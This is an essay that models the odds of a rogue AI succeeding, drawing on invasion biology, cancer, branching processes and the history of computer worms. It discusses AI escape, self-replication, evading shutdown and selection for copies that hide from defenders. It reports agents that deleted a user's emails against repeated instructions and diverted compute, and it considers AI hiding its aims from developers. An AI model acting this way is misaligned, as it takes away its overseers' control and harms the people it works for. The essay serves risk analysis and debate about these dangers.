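# What invasive species and cancer suggest about the odds that a rogue AI succeeds

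## Rogue units, base rates and the arithmetic of many attempts

Few of the species that people carry to new regions become harmful, and almost none of a body's cells escape its controls on growth and cause cancer. Invasive species and cancer are common all the same. The *tens rule*, a rule of thumb in invasion biology, holds that about one introduced species in ten becomes established and about one in ten of those becomes invasive or a pest. A far smaller share of a body's tens of trillions of cells ever starts a lethal tumour, but roughly two people in five are diagnosed with cancer during their lives.

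The tens rule began as a claim about organisms imported to Britain, according to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* Its exact figures are disputed, and *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* cites a later analysis that found no empirical support for them. But even a low rate can produce many invaders. Australia has 26,242 recorded alien plant species, of which 2,739 are classed as invasive, according to *Quantifying levels of biological invasion*.

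AI may come to show the same pattern. Companies run very many copies of their models, and a few of those copies may act against the people who run them. Even if any given rogue copy is very unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds also depends on how many there are and whether they all fail for the same reasons.

### Units, steps and rates

A *unit* is one member of the population being counted, such as an introduced species, a cell or an AI instance. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, and many instances can share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. A *rogue unit* pursues its own growth or goals against the system it belongs to or has entered. A unit can be rogue without intending anything, as a tumour cell is.

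Every rogue unit has to pass the same steps before it does serious damage.

| Step | Introduced species | Cancer cell | AI instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arise | Reaches the new region alive | Acquires mutations that loosen the controls on its growth | Begins to act against its developer or user |
| Persist | Survives and breeds without help | Survives the body's defences | Keeps running when someone tries to stop it |
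| Grow | Spreads beyond the first site | Multiplies and invades other tissue | Gains copies, computing power, money or access |
| Do harm | Damages crops or native species | Destroys the function of an organ | Brings about the outcome in question |

Invasion biologists call a species *introduced* when it has reached the region and *established* when it forms a stable breeding population. *Invasive* describes a later stage, but definitions of that stage vary. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* uses the word for established species that have spread widely, while the Hawaiian study uses it only for species that do harm.

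The *per-unit success rate*, p, is the chance that a single unit gets through every step. It equals the chance that a unit arises, times the chance that a unit that has arisen persists, and so on down the table. The tens rule starts from species that have already arrived, so it multiplies one in ten by one in ten and gives a p of 1%. Four steps at one in ten each would give one in 10,000. Because the chances are multiplied, a defence that cuts the chance of passing any one step tenfold also cuts p tenfold.

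A *base rate* is the share of past cases of a given kind that ended a given way. It is the natural first estimate of p, but it is only as reliable as the count of cases behind it. According to the flatworm study, nobody knows about the failures for most introductions. A plant that sprouts beside a port and dies in its first winter never enters the Australian list, so the share of *recorded* alien plants that turn invasive overstates the share of all arrivals that do. The same problem arises with AI, because an instance that starts to misbehave and stops two steps later may leave no trace that anyone reads.

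Cancer and invasion also differ in where the rogue unit comes from. A cancer cell comes from the body itself, so it begins with a blood supply and looks much like its neighbours, which makes it hard for the immune system to recognise. An introduced species has to find food and mates in a place where it did not evolve, though it may have left its usual enemies behind. An AI instance could be in either position. One that misbehaves inside its developer's data centre is like a cancer cell, because it starts with whatever access its job gave it. A copy that gets itself running on somebody else's machines is closer to an introduced species.

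### The chance of at least one success

Let N be the number of units that each have a chance to succeed, and suppose that each succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the rest. One unit fails with probability 1 − p. All N fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), and p and N then matter only through their product. That product is also the average number of successes to expect. At Np = 0.1 the chance of at least one success is about 10%. At Np = 1 it is 63%, and at Np = 3 it is 95%. A success therefore becomes likely once N times p gets near 1. The number of units needed for a given chance looks like this:

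| Per-unit success rate p | Units for a 50% chance | Units for 95% | Units for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 69 million | about 300 million | about 461 million |

The bottom row matters because people expect to run that many instances. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. For a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, their central estimate is about 1.9 billion. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, which is nearly the same as an instance. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI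 could deploy about 7 million "human-equivalent" workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

These two estimates count different things, but N and p in the formula have to refer to the same unit. A success rate per session, for example, can't be used with a number of queries. How long each unit runs also matters, because an agent that works nonstop for a year has more chances to go wrong than one that closes after an hour.

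The argument doesn't require every attempt to have the same chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query to a language model its own probability p_i of producing some unwanted behaviour. The chance that at least one of n queries does so, which they call the *aggregate risk*, is 1 minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms. They worry that developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions a day. If a behaviour appears once in a million queries, a test of a thousand queries will miss it 999 times in 1,000, but a billion queries will produce it about a thousand times. This covers only the first step in the table. A model that produces a power-seeking answer has at most arisen as a rogue unit, and it may still fail at a later step.

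A long record of failures is less reassuring than it seems, because it cannot prove that success is impossible. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, treat repeated jumps of an animal virus into people as coin tosses in which heads means a pandemic. When N tosses have all come up tails, their upper bound on the chance of heads is the largest value that would still make such a run at least 50% likely. After 100 failures this bound is about 0.7%. It keeps shrinking as failures accumulate, but it never reaches zero.

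After 100,000 harmless instances, the same bound on p is about seven in a million. If the true p were that high, 100 million further instances would produce roughly 700 successes. The true p may be far lower, or zero. We can't distinguish these cases using the record, because the future population is a thousand times the size of the one already observed.

### Lines that grow and lines that die out

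The arithmetic so far gives each unit one chance and no successors. But species and cells reproduce, and much of their success or failure happens over generations. The standard tool is the *branching process*, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed in the nineteenth century to work out how often surnames die out. Each unit leaves a random number of successors, with average R, and each successor does the same independently of the others. In *The Branching Process*, Xia (2025) applies it to invading hornets, new mutations and epidemics, and suggests using it for a cancer cell that invades a new tissue.

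The chance of extinction follows from one observation. Let q be the probability that the line from a single founder eventually dies out. If the founder leaves k successors, the line dies out only if all k of their lines do, which has probability q^k. Averaging q^k over the possible values of k must give back q. When the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of independent random events), the average works out to e^(−R(1 − q)). Writing s = 1 − q for the chance that the line survives gives

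1 − s = e^(−Rs).

The value s = 0 always solves this equation. If R is 1 or less, it is the only solution, and extinction is certain. If R is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which is the survival chance.

At R = 1.1 a population grows by an average of 10% a generation, but s is only about 0.18, so about 82% of founders leave lines that die out. The risk of dying out is highest at the start, because a founder with an average of 1.1 successors has a one-in-three chance of leaving none. With 20 separate lines, the chance that all die out is 0.82 to the power of 20, or about 2%, so there is a 98% chance that at least one persists. This is the earlier formula for at least one success, with s in place of p.

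Real reproduction is often more uneven than a Poisson distribution allows, with many units leaving no offspring and a few leaving many. Xia also uses a geometric distribution, which has this shape and gives each founder's line a 1/R chance of extinction. At R = 1.1, that chance is 91%, and 20 founders have about an 85% chance of leaving at least one surviving line. Two populations with the same average growth can therefore have noticeably different odds of survival.

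R also depends on the unit's surroundings. Yellow-legged Asian hornet queens average 3.9 reproducing daughters each in France, where the species faces one distantly related competitor, and 1.3 in South Korea, where seven close relatives already lived. Under the Poisson assumption, a lone queen's line dies out about 2% of the time in France and 58% of the time in South Korea. Xia likens this to one type of adrenal cancer, whose cells grow faster in the liver than in the lungs or lymph nodes.

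Below the threshold, starting with more founders, even a million, only delays extinction. In Xia's hypothetical example, 50 of 100 hornet queens leave no reproducing daughter, 30 leave one and 20 leave two, for an average of 0.7. Half of the lines die out within one generation, 70% within two and 81% within three, and eventually all of them do.

There are two ways around this. First, new founders can keep arriving, which sustains the population even though every line dies out. With ten arrivals per generation and R = 0.9, the population averages about 100 units. Second, a line can change. A virus new to its host is often poorly adapted and must evolve to escape extinction (Alexander and Day, 2010, *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*). Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a virus that needed three adaptations to spread between people. Its R was 0 at first, 0.1 after the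 first and second adaptations, and 2 after the third. In one run, 6,173 introductions came before the one that took off. Only 0.16% of the outbreaks had gone beyond two cases, so an observer would have had almost no warning. Once lines can change, p is tiny instead of zero, and the number of attempts matters again.

Applying this to AI requires defining a successor. The obvious candidate is another copy that the instance itself starts, and at present people decide which copies run. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses a distinction between *breeder* scenarios, in which humans control the reproduction of AI systems, and *ecosystem* scenarios, in which they do not. A rogue instance's R is close to zero in a breeder scenario, unless it can start copies that nobody notices, but could take any value in an ecosystem scenario. Unlike a single cell, an AI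 instance might also do great harm without leaving any successors, and the threshold at R = 1 would not protect against that.

### Three views of the same arithmetic

Nobody in the debate disputes the formula. The disagreement is about what to put into it.

On one view, most rogue units fail, and AI systems make poor rogues. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated, because people choose which ones to keep and can choose docile ones. They are answering the claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) adds that the danger would be real if AI systems began to reproduce on their own and compete freely.

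The opposing view is that with enough units, one is almost certain to succeed. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an early discussion of the term, held that a single rogue AI could do a lot of damage with the computing power now available. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* calls it "basically guaranteed" that somebody's instance of a superintelligent AI will go rogue unless developers change course, and criticises people for treating a 1% misbehaviour rate as good news.

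Another position is that biological rates cannot calibrate AI risk at all, because the units are too different. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry offers an argument for this position when rejecting a comparison between AI and the virus behind COVID-19, on the grounds that wild selection had shaped the virus's ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, while today's AI systems have undergone only domestication. But Boudry also takes some reassurance from the fact that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, and the same objection applies to that comparison, because parasites have the same long history of wild selection.

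Much of the disagreement is over the size of p, the chance that any one instance succeeds. With 100 million instances, a p of one in a billion gives about a 10% chance of at least one success, while a p of one in ten million makes at least one success almost certain. No one has measured p for serious harm well enough to choose between these values.

The odds also depend on whether p stays fixed as N grows. If defenders improve so that p halves each time the population doubles, the expected number of successes, Np, stays the same. The formula assumes that units fail independently, but instances with the same weights may fail or succeed together. If they all behave identically, the chance of at least one success is p, however many are running.

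The odds also depend on what counts as success. The 1% in the complaint about misbehaviour is a rate of lying, cheating or stealing, and at that rate 299 instances give a 95% chance of at least one such act. The chance that an instance goes on to defeat everyone who tries to stop it could be many orders of magnitude smaller than 1%.

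## The case that most rogue units fail

Most rogue units can fail even if no single step is especially hard. Suppose an AI instance that has turned against its operator must escape notice, keep running when someone tries to stop it, obtain computing power or money, grow faster than defenders can cut it back, and do serious damage. If it has a 20% chance of succeeding at each of these five steps, its chance of completing them all is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

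The multiplication works only if each 20% is the chance that a unit passes a step *given that it has passed the earlier ones*. The average pass rate among all units can be much lower than that, because a unit that passes one hard step is often the kind that would pass the next. Suppose that one instance in 100 is skilled enough to pass any step 90% of the time, while the rest pass about 19% of the time. The average pass rate at each step is still 20%. But a randomly chosen instance has about a 1 in 160 chance of passing all five, almost twenty times what multiplying the averages would give, and nearly all the successes come from the skilled few.

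A rogue unit also starts small, when a lineage is most likely to die out, and it starts among rivals. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay on feral AI pointed out that every processor belongs to someone who has their own use for it. Boudry agreed and added that an escaped system would face an entire industry trying to hunt it down.

### Bred for docility

Boudry's main argument is about an earlier stage, the chance that an AI system turns rogue at all. It began as a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish because AI development has everything selection needs: variation, inheritance, and differences in how much each variant reproduces.

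Boudry and Friederich accept this but point out that dog breeding has the same features. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which made dogs meek. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and AI systems still fit that definition, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. If developers retrain or discard systems that deceive or seek power, those traits are less likely to be passed on.

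Commercial competition does not have to reverse this either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its developers understand so little of how it works. But they note that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. Sometimes this went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

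In 2026 Boudry condensed the argument into *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that responds to three researchers who think AI is closer to uncontrolled evolution. One of their objections is that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that dogs also had countless breeders, who bred them for different traits according to their tastes, and that similar variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all converge on one selfish type. This is a good answer to the worry that AI systems in general will become selfish, but a weaker answer to the worry that at least one will, since a wider variety of breeders also means more chances that somebody breeds a dangerous system.

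Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, because an army could deliberately breed them for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

The argument also covers only one route to a rogue AI. Boudry and Friederich set aside *instrumental convergence*, the idea that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may pursue them even if natural selection never shaped it. Boudry finds that idea weak and notes that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only make chess moves, so this is little evidence about agents that can use the internet. According to Boudry's summary of their paper, Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than Boudry is.

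A system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich argue that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They accept that a deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe other than through natural selection.

Breeders can also select only against what they see, which matters a great deal when there are many instances. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that judging systems by their behaviour makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures. Jones and colleagues had the same worry about testing a model on far fewer queries than it will later answer. Selection can make rogue instances rare, but it stops working once they are too rare for the tests to detect.

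### What an escaped system would meet

Domestication might also make AI systems bad at surviving on their own. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic species return to the wild, domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive there. But domestic animals and plants have still established themselves in the wild, sometimes to people's frustration. Another reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them and are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. An AI system that escaped might likewise keep most of its training. This is less reassuring if it escaped *because* its training had failed, since it would then be atypical.

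Boudry thinks AI systems are probably bound to go feral at some point, through an accident or deliberate release, and that they would then be very hard to stamp out. Every attempt to remove them would spare the ones best at evading removal, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. He therefore supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

Boudry expects an arms race to follow, with neither side winning for good. Well-behaved AI systems would hunt the feral ones, and parasites, he notes, rarely drive their hosts extinct. People wiped out several large animals in the late Pleistocene, but those animals had no defenders as clever as their hunters, whereas a feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. Boudry sees one way this defense could fail, if a rogue AI with a slight advantage improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, but he considers that very implausible.

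Boudry is optimistic mainly about the later steps. He grants that some systems will probably escape and persist, but argues that defending systems will keep them from growing large enough to do catastrophic harm. His argument depends on the defending systems being numerous, loyal and roughly as capable as the ones that escape.

### The malware record

Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI. Self-spreading programs have circulated since the 1980s, and some alter their own code to escape detection, but they have not taken over the internet. The best comparison is with *worms*, which spread from machine to machine without anyone having to open a file.

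Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) reports that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Code Red reached nearly 360,000 machines, most of them within 12 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003). Sapphire, also known as Slammer, was only 376 bytes long. In January 2003 it doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds during its first minute and infected at least 75,000 servers within ten minutes. Its traffic then clogged the networks it was using to spread.

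By that time Slammer had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. Defenders had no time to stop it. The number of vulnerable machines limited the outbreak, and that number was smaller than it might have been because Microsoft had issued a patch the previous summer. The worm also carried no instructions to destroy anything.

Defenders did have time to respond to Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008. Infected computers checked a changing list of internet addresses for instructions. By early February 2009, a group of companies and institutions had begun registering those addresses before the worm's operators could, so infected machines contacted the defenders' servers instead (Microsoft, *The Story of Conficker, part 2*, 2009). ICANN (2010), the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, describes a containment effort of nearly a year.

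The group cut the operators off from the millions of infected machines but couldn't clean them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* quotes the group's chairman as saying, "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died". Years later, after the operators had all but abandoned the worm, nearly a million computers still carried it. The worm persisted for years without ever succeeding, which is close to what Boudry predicts for feral AI.

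The worst cases came in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code happened to contain a kill switch. NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think attacks like these could have cost around $100 billion with modest changes to the code. So the record looks reassuring partly because of luck and the attackers' restraint, and neither can be relied on in future.

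These worms also show how a chain of steps can weaken all at once when most of the protection comes from a single hard step. Halstead and Righetti find that the hardest step, often by a factor of ten or more, is developing an *elite exploit*, a way to seize control of widely used software remotely without the user doing anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. This removed the hard step for everyone, and WannaCry and NotPetya both used the exploits within two months.

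AI could do the same. In a small survey conducted before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared, the median expert expected that by 2031 AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) expected this by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because models became much better at developing exploits in 2026.

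A more basic objection to the comparison is that the old worms could not plan or learn. Slammer had one method of attack, and a single patch defeated every copy. The people who wrote worms and the people who fought them could both adapt, and their skills were broadly similar. The record is therefore weak evidence about a contest in which the attacking program is more skilled than the defenders. In 2026 researchers at the CleverHans lab built a prototype worm that uses a language model to adapt its attack to each machine.

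AI worms may also lack some of the weak points that defenders once relied on. Conficker depended on a list of addresses, and WannaCry had a kill switch in its code. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small AI models might be only "months away" from copying themselves across household devices, with "no centralized point to shut off", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026).

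Even if AI worms resemble earlier worms, the record cannot show that p is tiny. Millions of computers ran Conficker, but they all ran much the same code and lost contact with its operators for the same reason, so they are closer to one failed attempt than to millions. If there have been 50 independent attempts by major worms and none caused a catastrophe, the upper bound that Arinaminpathy and McLean used for pandemics puts the chance per attempt at 1.4% or less. Counting a million distinct malicious programs would lower the bound to about 7 in 10 million, but most of those programs could never have caused a catastrophe, so including them makes the record look more informative than it is.

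### Tests on weak targets

More direct evidence comes from AI systems that copy themselves, but security experts have warned against reading too much into it. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that AI agents had broken into a series of computers, copied their own weights across and launched working replicas that continued the attack. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools, and pointed them at machines that were vulnerable by design. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks reported by Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

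The copies were also large. One set of weights took up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer, and moving that much data across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. A frontier model would also need far more computing power than most hacked machines have. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive, told Live Science that self-replication was "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Mythos.

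These are good reasons to think that most escape attempts would fail today. They are weaker reasons to expect later attempts to fail, since smaller models are becoming more capable and most of the internet is not a well-monitored company network. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment and thinks it will soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI. A model's size also matters less if a rogue instance does its damage from inside its developer's data centre, where it doesn't have to move its weights.

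### How small p has to be

If the view is right and a rogue instance has only a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing all five steps, almost every rogue instance will fail. But if there are 10,000 of them and their outcomes are independent, about three will succeed on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%.

The view therefore holds only if p is much smaller than 1/N, where N here includes only the instances that have already turned rogue. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds to about 1%, p must be at most 1/(100N). The last column of this table shows what that requires if all five steps are equally hard.

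| Rogue instances | Largest p for a 1% chance of any success | Chance of passing each step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 6% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

The table is more favorable to this view than one might expect. Defenders can compensate for a millionfold increase in rogue instances by cutting a rogue's chance of success at each step from 16% to 1%. Domestication also helps by reducing the number of rogue instances. If one instance in 10,000 turns rogue, a population of 100 million contains 10,000 rogues, and defenders need only cut the chance per step to 6%.

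But all five steps have to stay hard, and Boudry concedes that feral systems are likely to escape and hard to stamp out. If so, the steps of escaping notice and staying in operation add little protection. The other three steps would have to limit each of 10,000 rogue instances to a one-in-a-million chance of success. Even the most skilled instances could then have only about a 1% chance of passing each step.

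## The case that enough units make success near-certain

Those limits assume a fixed number of rogue instances that each make one attempt. But companies start new instances every day and show no sign of stopping. Even a very small chance of success per attempt can add up to near-certainty if the attempts continue long enough.

Let p now be the chance that one unit succeeds during one *period*, such as a day. If N units run in each of T periods, there are NT chances in all, and

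chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

Suppose a million instances run every day, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per day of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% on a given day, 31% over a year and 97% over ten years. If the population doubles every year while each instance's daily chance stays the same, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 92% within three years.

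Time alone doesn't guarantee a success, though. If N stays at a million and p halves every year, the expected number of successes is 0.365 in the first year and halves each year after that. The total never exceeds 0.73, so the chance of a success levels off at 52% even if the instances run forever. If N doubles every year while p halves, each year adds another 0.365 expected successes, and a success becomes certain in the long run. Defenders therefore have to keep lowering p appreciably faster than the population grows.

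Epidemiologists face a similar problem with pandemic flu. Marc Lipsitch of the Harvard School of Public Health explained in Harvard Gazette's *Containment buys time but…* (2006) that if a dangerous strain is likely to reach people once, it is likely to reach them several times. Containing the first outbreak would then probably only delay a pandemic. If each containment effort had a 90% chance of working, the chance that the first seven all worked would be 48%.

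Biologists who engineer bacteria work with much larger numbers. They build in safeguards such as *kill switches*, which are meant to stop the bacteria from surviving outside their intended setting. The US National Institutes of Health considers a safeguard safe enough if fewer than one cell in 100 million escapes, but *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* warns that this may not be enough as people use engineered organisms more widely. A litre of dense culture holds around a trillion bacteria, so the guideline would allow nearly 10,000 to escape. According to *From domination to partnership*, the best safeguard tested in a laboratory lets through about one cell in 100 billion, which would still be about ten per litre.

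Yet the same article reports that engineered bacteria deliberately released on a large scale quickly declined or merged into the local community, and none spread out of control. Even when large numbers make escape almost certain, the escapees may all fail if they compete badly.

### Somebody's instance

In the simplest version of the argument about AI, only one person's copy of a superintelligent model has to go rogue. The owner might tell it to, it might misread a command, or it might go rogue for no obvious reason. If enough copies are running, one of these will happen somewhere.

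Weaker systems already do something like this. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists three incidents from a three-week period in early 2026. One AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, and ignored repeated instructions to stop. A third, in China, reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

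Krueger calls these three incidents a pattern, and they do show that agents can begin to act against the people they work for. But Yue managed to shut the agent down, so it failed at the next step. Three incidents are also weak evidence of how often this happens unless we know how many agents were running, which could have been thousands or millions.

The complaint about treating a 1% misbehaviour rate as good news is also about the number of agents. At that rate, 100 out of 10,000 agents misbehave. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces that to ten, but if the developer then runs 100,000 agents, the number returns to 100.

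Developers may not know the true rate either. Krueger argues that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Müller and colleagues worry that tests of behaviour miss rare failures, but they think developers will have to rely on them as systems grow more complex.

### Users, instances and independent chances

AI populations are already large, though some published figures count users and others count agents. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company used roughly 10,000 agents in September to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The work took 88 hours, according to Metz, in *OpenAI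 says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If every agent ran the whole time, their combined running time was about a century.

The number of users can be far above or far below the number of instances. If a billion people each used a chatbot for ten minutes a day, spread evenly over the day, only about 7 million instances would be running at any moment. But one user can also start many instances. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's researchers proved one mathematical result using a prompt that told the model to share the work among up to 64 agents. Activity is also a separate measure from the number of instances. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said developers were putting more than 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text) through its models every minute. That volume could come from a few million busy agents or a much larger number of slow ones.

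None of these figures is the number of independent chances. The 10,000 agents all ran on the same unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and worked on the same problem for the same company. Whatever led one of them to misbehave could easily have affected the rest.

The right unit to count depends on why an instance goes rogue. If the main danger is that someone orders it to, each user with bad intentions is a separate chance. If the main danger is a misread command, each task is closer to the right unit. If the main danger is a flaw that training left in the weights, every copy shares it, so the number of different models matters more. There are billions of tasks but only a modest number of frontier models, so the argument that enough units make success near-certain is much stronger for misread commands than for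 flawed weights.

### Selection for escape

The argument so far has treated p as fixed or falling, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give a reason it might rise. In April 2026 they published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argue that imperfect containment of an evolving organism "is bound to undermine its own efficiency", because containment favours whatever can get around it. Boudry's comparison with antibiotics comes from this argument.

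Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system have escaped, and ten of them have a heritable trait that helps them hide. Each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait, and the survivors quadruple before the next sweep.

| Sweeps so far | Ordinary copies left | Hidden copies left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
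| 12 | 0 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |

The number of hidden copies doubles each cycle. After twelve sweeps the population is back to its original size and every copy can hide, even though the defenders seemed to have almost won after two.

Selection for escape doesn't always lead to escape. If each sweep removed 80% of the hidden copies and the survivors then quadrupled, hidden copies would still become a larger share of the population, but their numbers would shrink by a fifth every cycle until they died out. Control can be imperfect as long as it keeps even the most resistant type from replacing itself. Vaccinators eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. Eradication is still hard. Boudry points out that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated.

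Müller and colleagues think AI would be harder to control than bacteria. A bacterium has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas an AI system could pass on what it has learned or improve its own design, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. It could also borrow existing code, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria and cancers reuse programs in the body's genome. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* takes this comparison from their paper. If so, a lineage of AI systems might need far fewer attempts to escape control than the biological cases suggest.

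Breeding may not help as much as Boudry hopes either. Farmers usually select for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. And a dangerous lineage needn't be very intelligent. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence, so even fairly simple AI systems could belong in N.

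The paper became associated with invasive species mostly through the press. TechRadar ran the headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, but none of the researchers quoted in the article makes that comparison, and their institute's announcement compares AI with bacteria and pests that evolve resistance. Perrigo (2026) does make the comparison, in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, prompted by rogue OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An invasive species often succeeds with traits it had on arrival, so past invasions are evidence of how large p is at the start, whereas antibiotic resistance shows how p can grow after people start fighting back.

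Selection for escape also requires something to select. Thousands of identical copies that never reproduce cannot evolve, however many of them defenders miss. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties:

- it can start new instances by itself;
- its prompts, memories, code or other changes persist from one version to the next;
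- it has some way to produce variants;
- some pressure, such as a benchmark or the need to avoid removal, favours certain variants;
- it can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud account.

Rules could forbid AI systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Either rule would make it harder for a lineage of rogue AIs to start, so defenders wouldn't have to rely on catching every member later.

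### The "Wuhan moment"

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warned that AI could be near a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Steels's academy, KVAB, says in *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026) that such a moment will come sooner or later unless people keep full control over how AI agents replicate.

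In their July reply, Müller and colleagues accept Boudry's point that the virus, unlike AI, had a long history of selection in the wild. They say the similarity they meant was that people already knew how new diseases could jump from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes before the pandemic. This answers Boudry's objection but weakens the comparison as evidence about p, because it now shows that governments can neglect a known danger, not how likely an AI lineage is to spread.

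Their main evidence that the danger is close is that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. The second finding comes from the Palisade experiment, so the earlier cautions about instructed models and weak targets apply to it.

The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Müller and colleagues go further and say that, when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That could justify strict controls even if a rogue AI were unlikely to succeed, so it isn't evidence that success is near-certain. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper was more cautious about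 the present, acknowledging that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that catastrophe is less likely while humans control AI's reproduction.

### The argument from cancer

Another version of the argument compares a swarm of self-replicating robots to a body that can develop cancer. Each robot is like a cell, working with the others towards a shared goal, but corrupted data, unfamiliar surroundings or a hostile instruction could turn one against that goal. Most such robots would be easy to catch, but given enough time, one would pass every check while copying itself and using up the swarm's resources. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve defences against cancer, and it still kills around 10 million people a year.

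That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because natural selection does little to prevent deaths that come after an animal has finished breeding. Operators can also restore robots and AI systems from a clean copy, a defence that cells lack.

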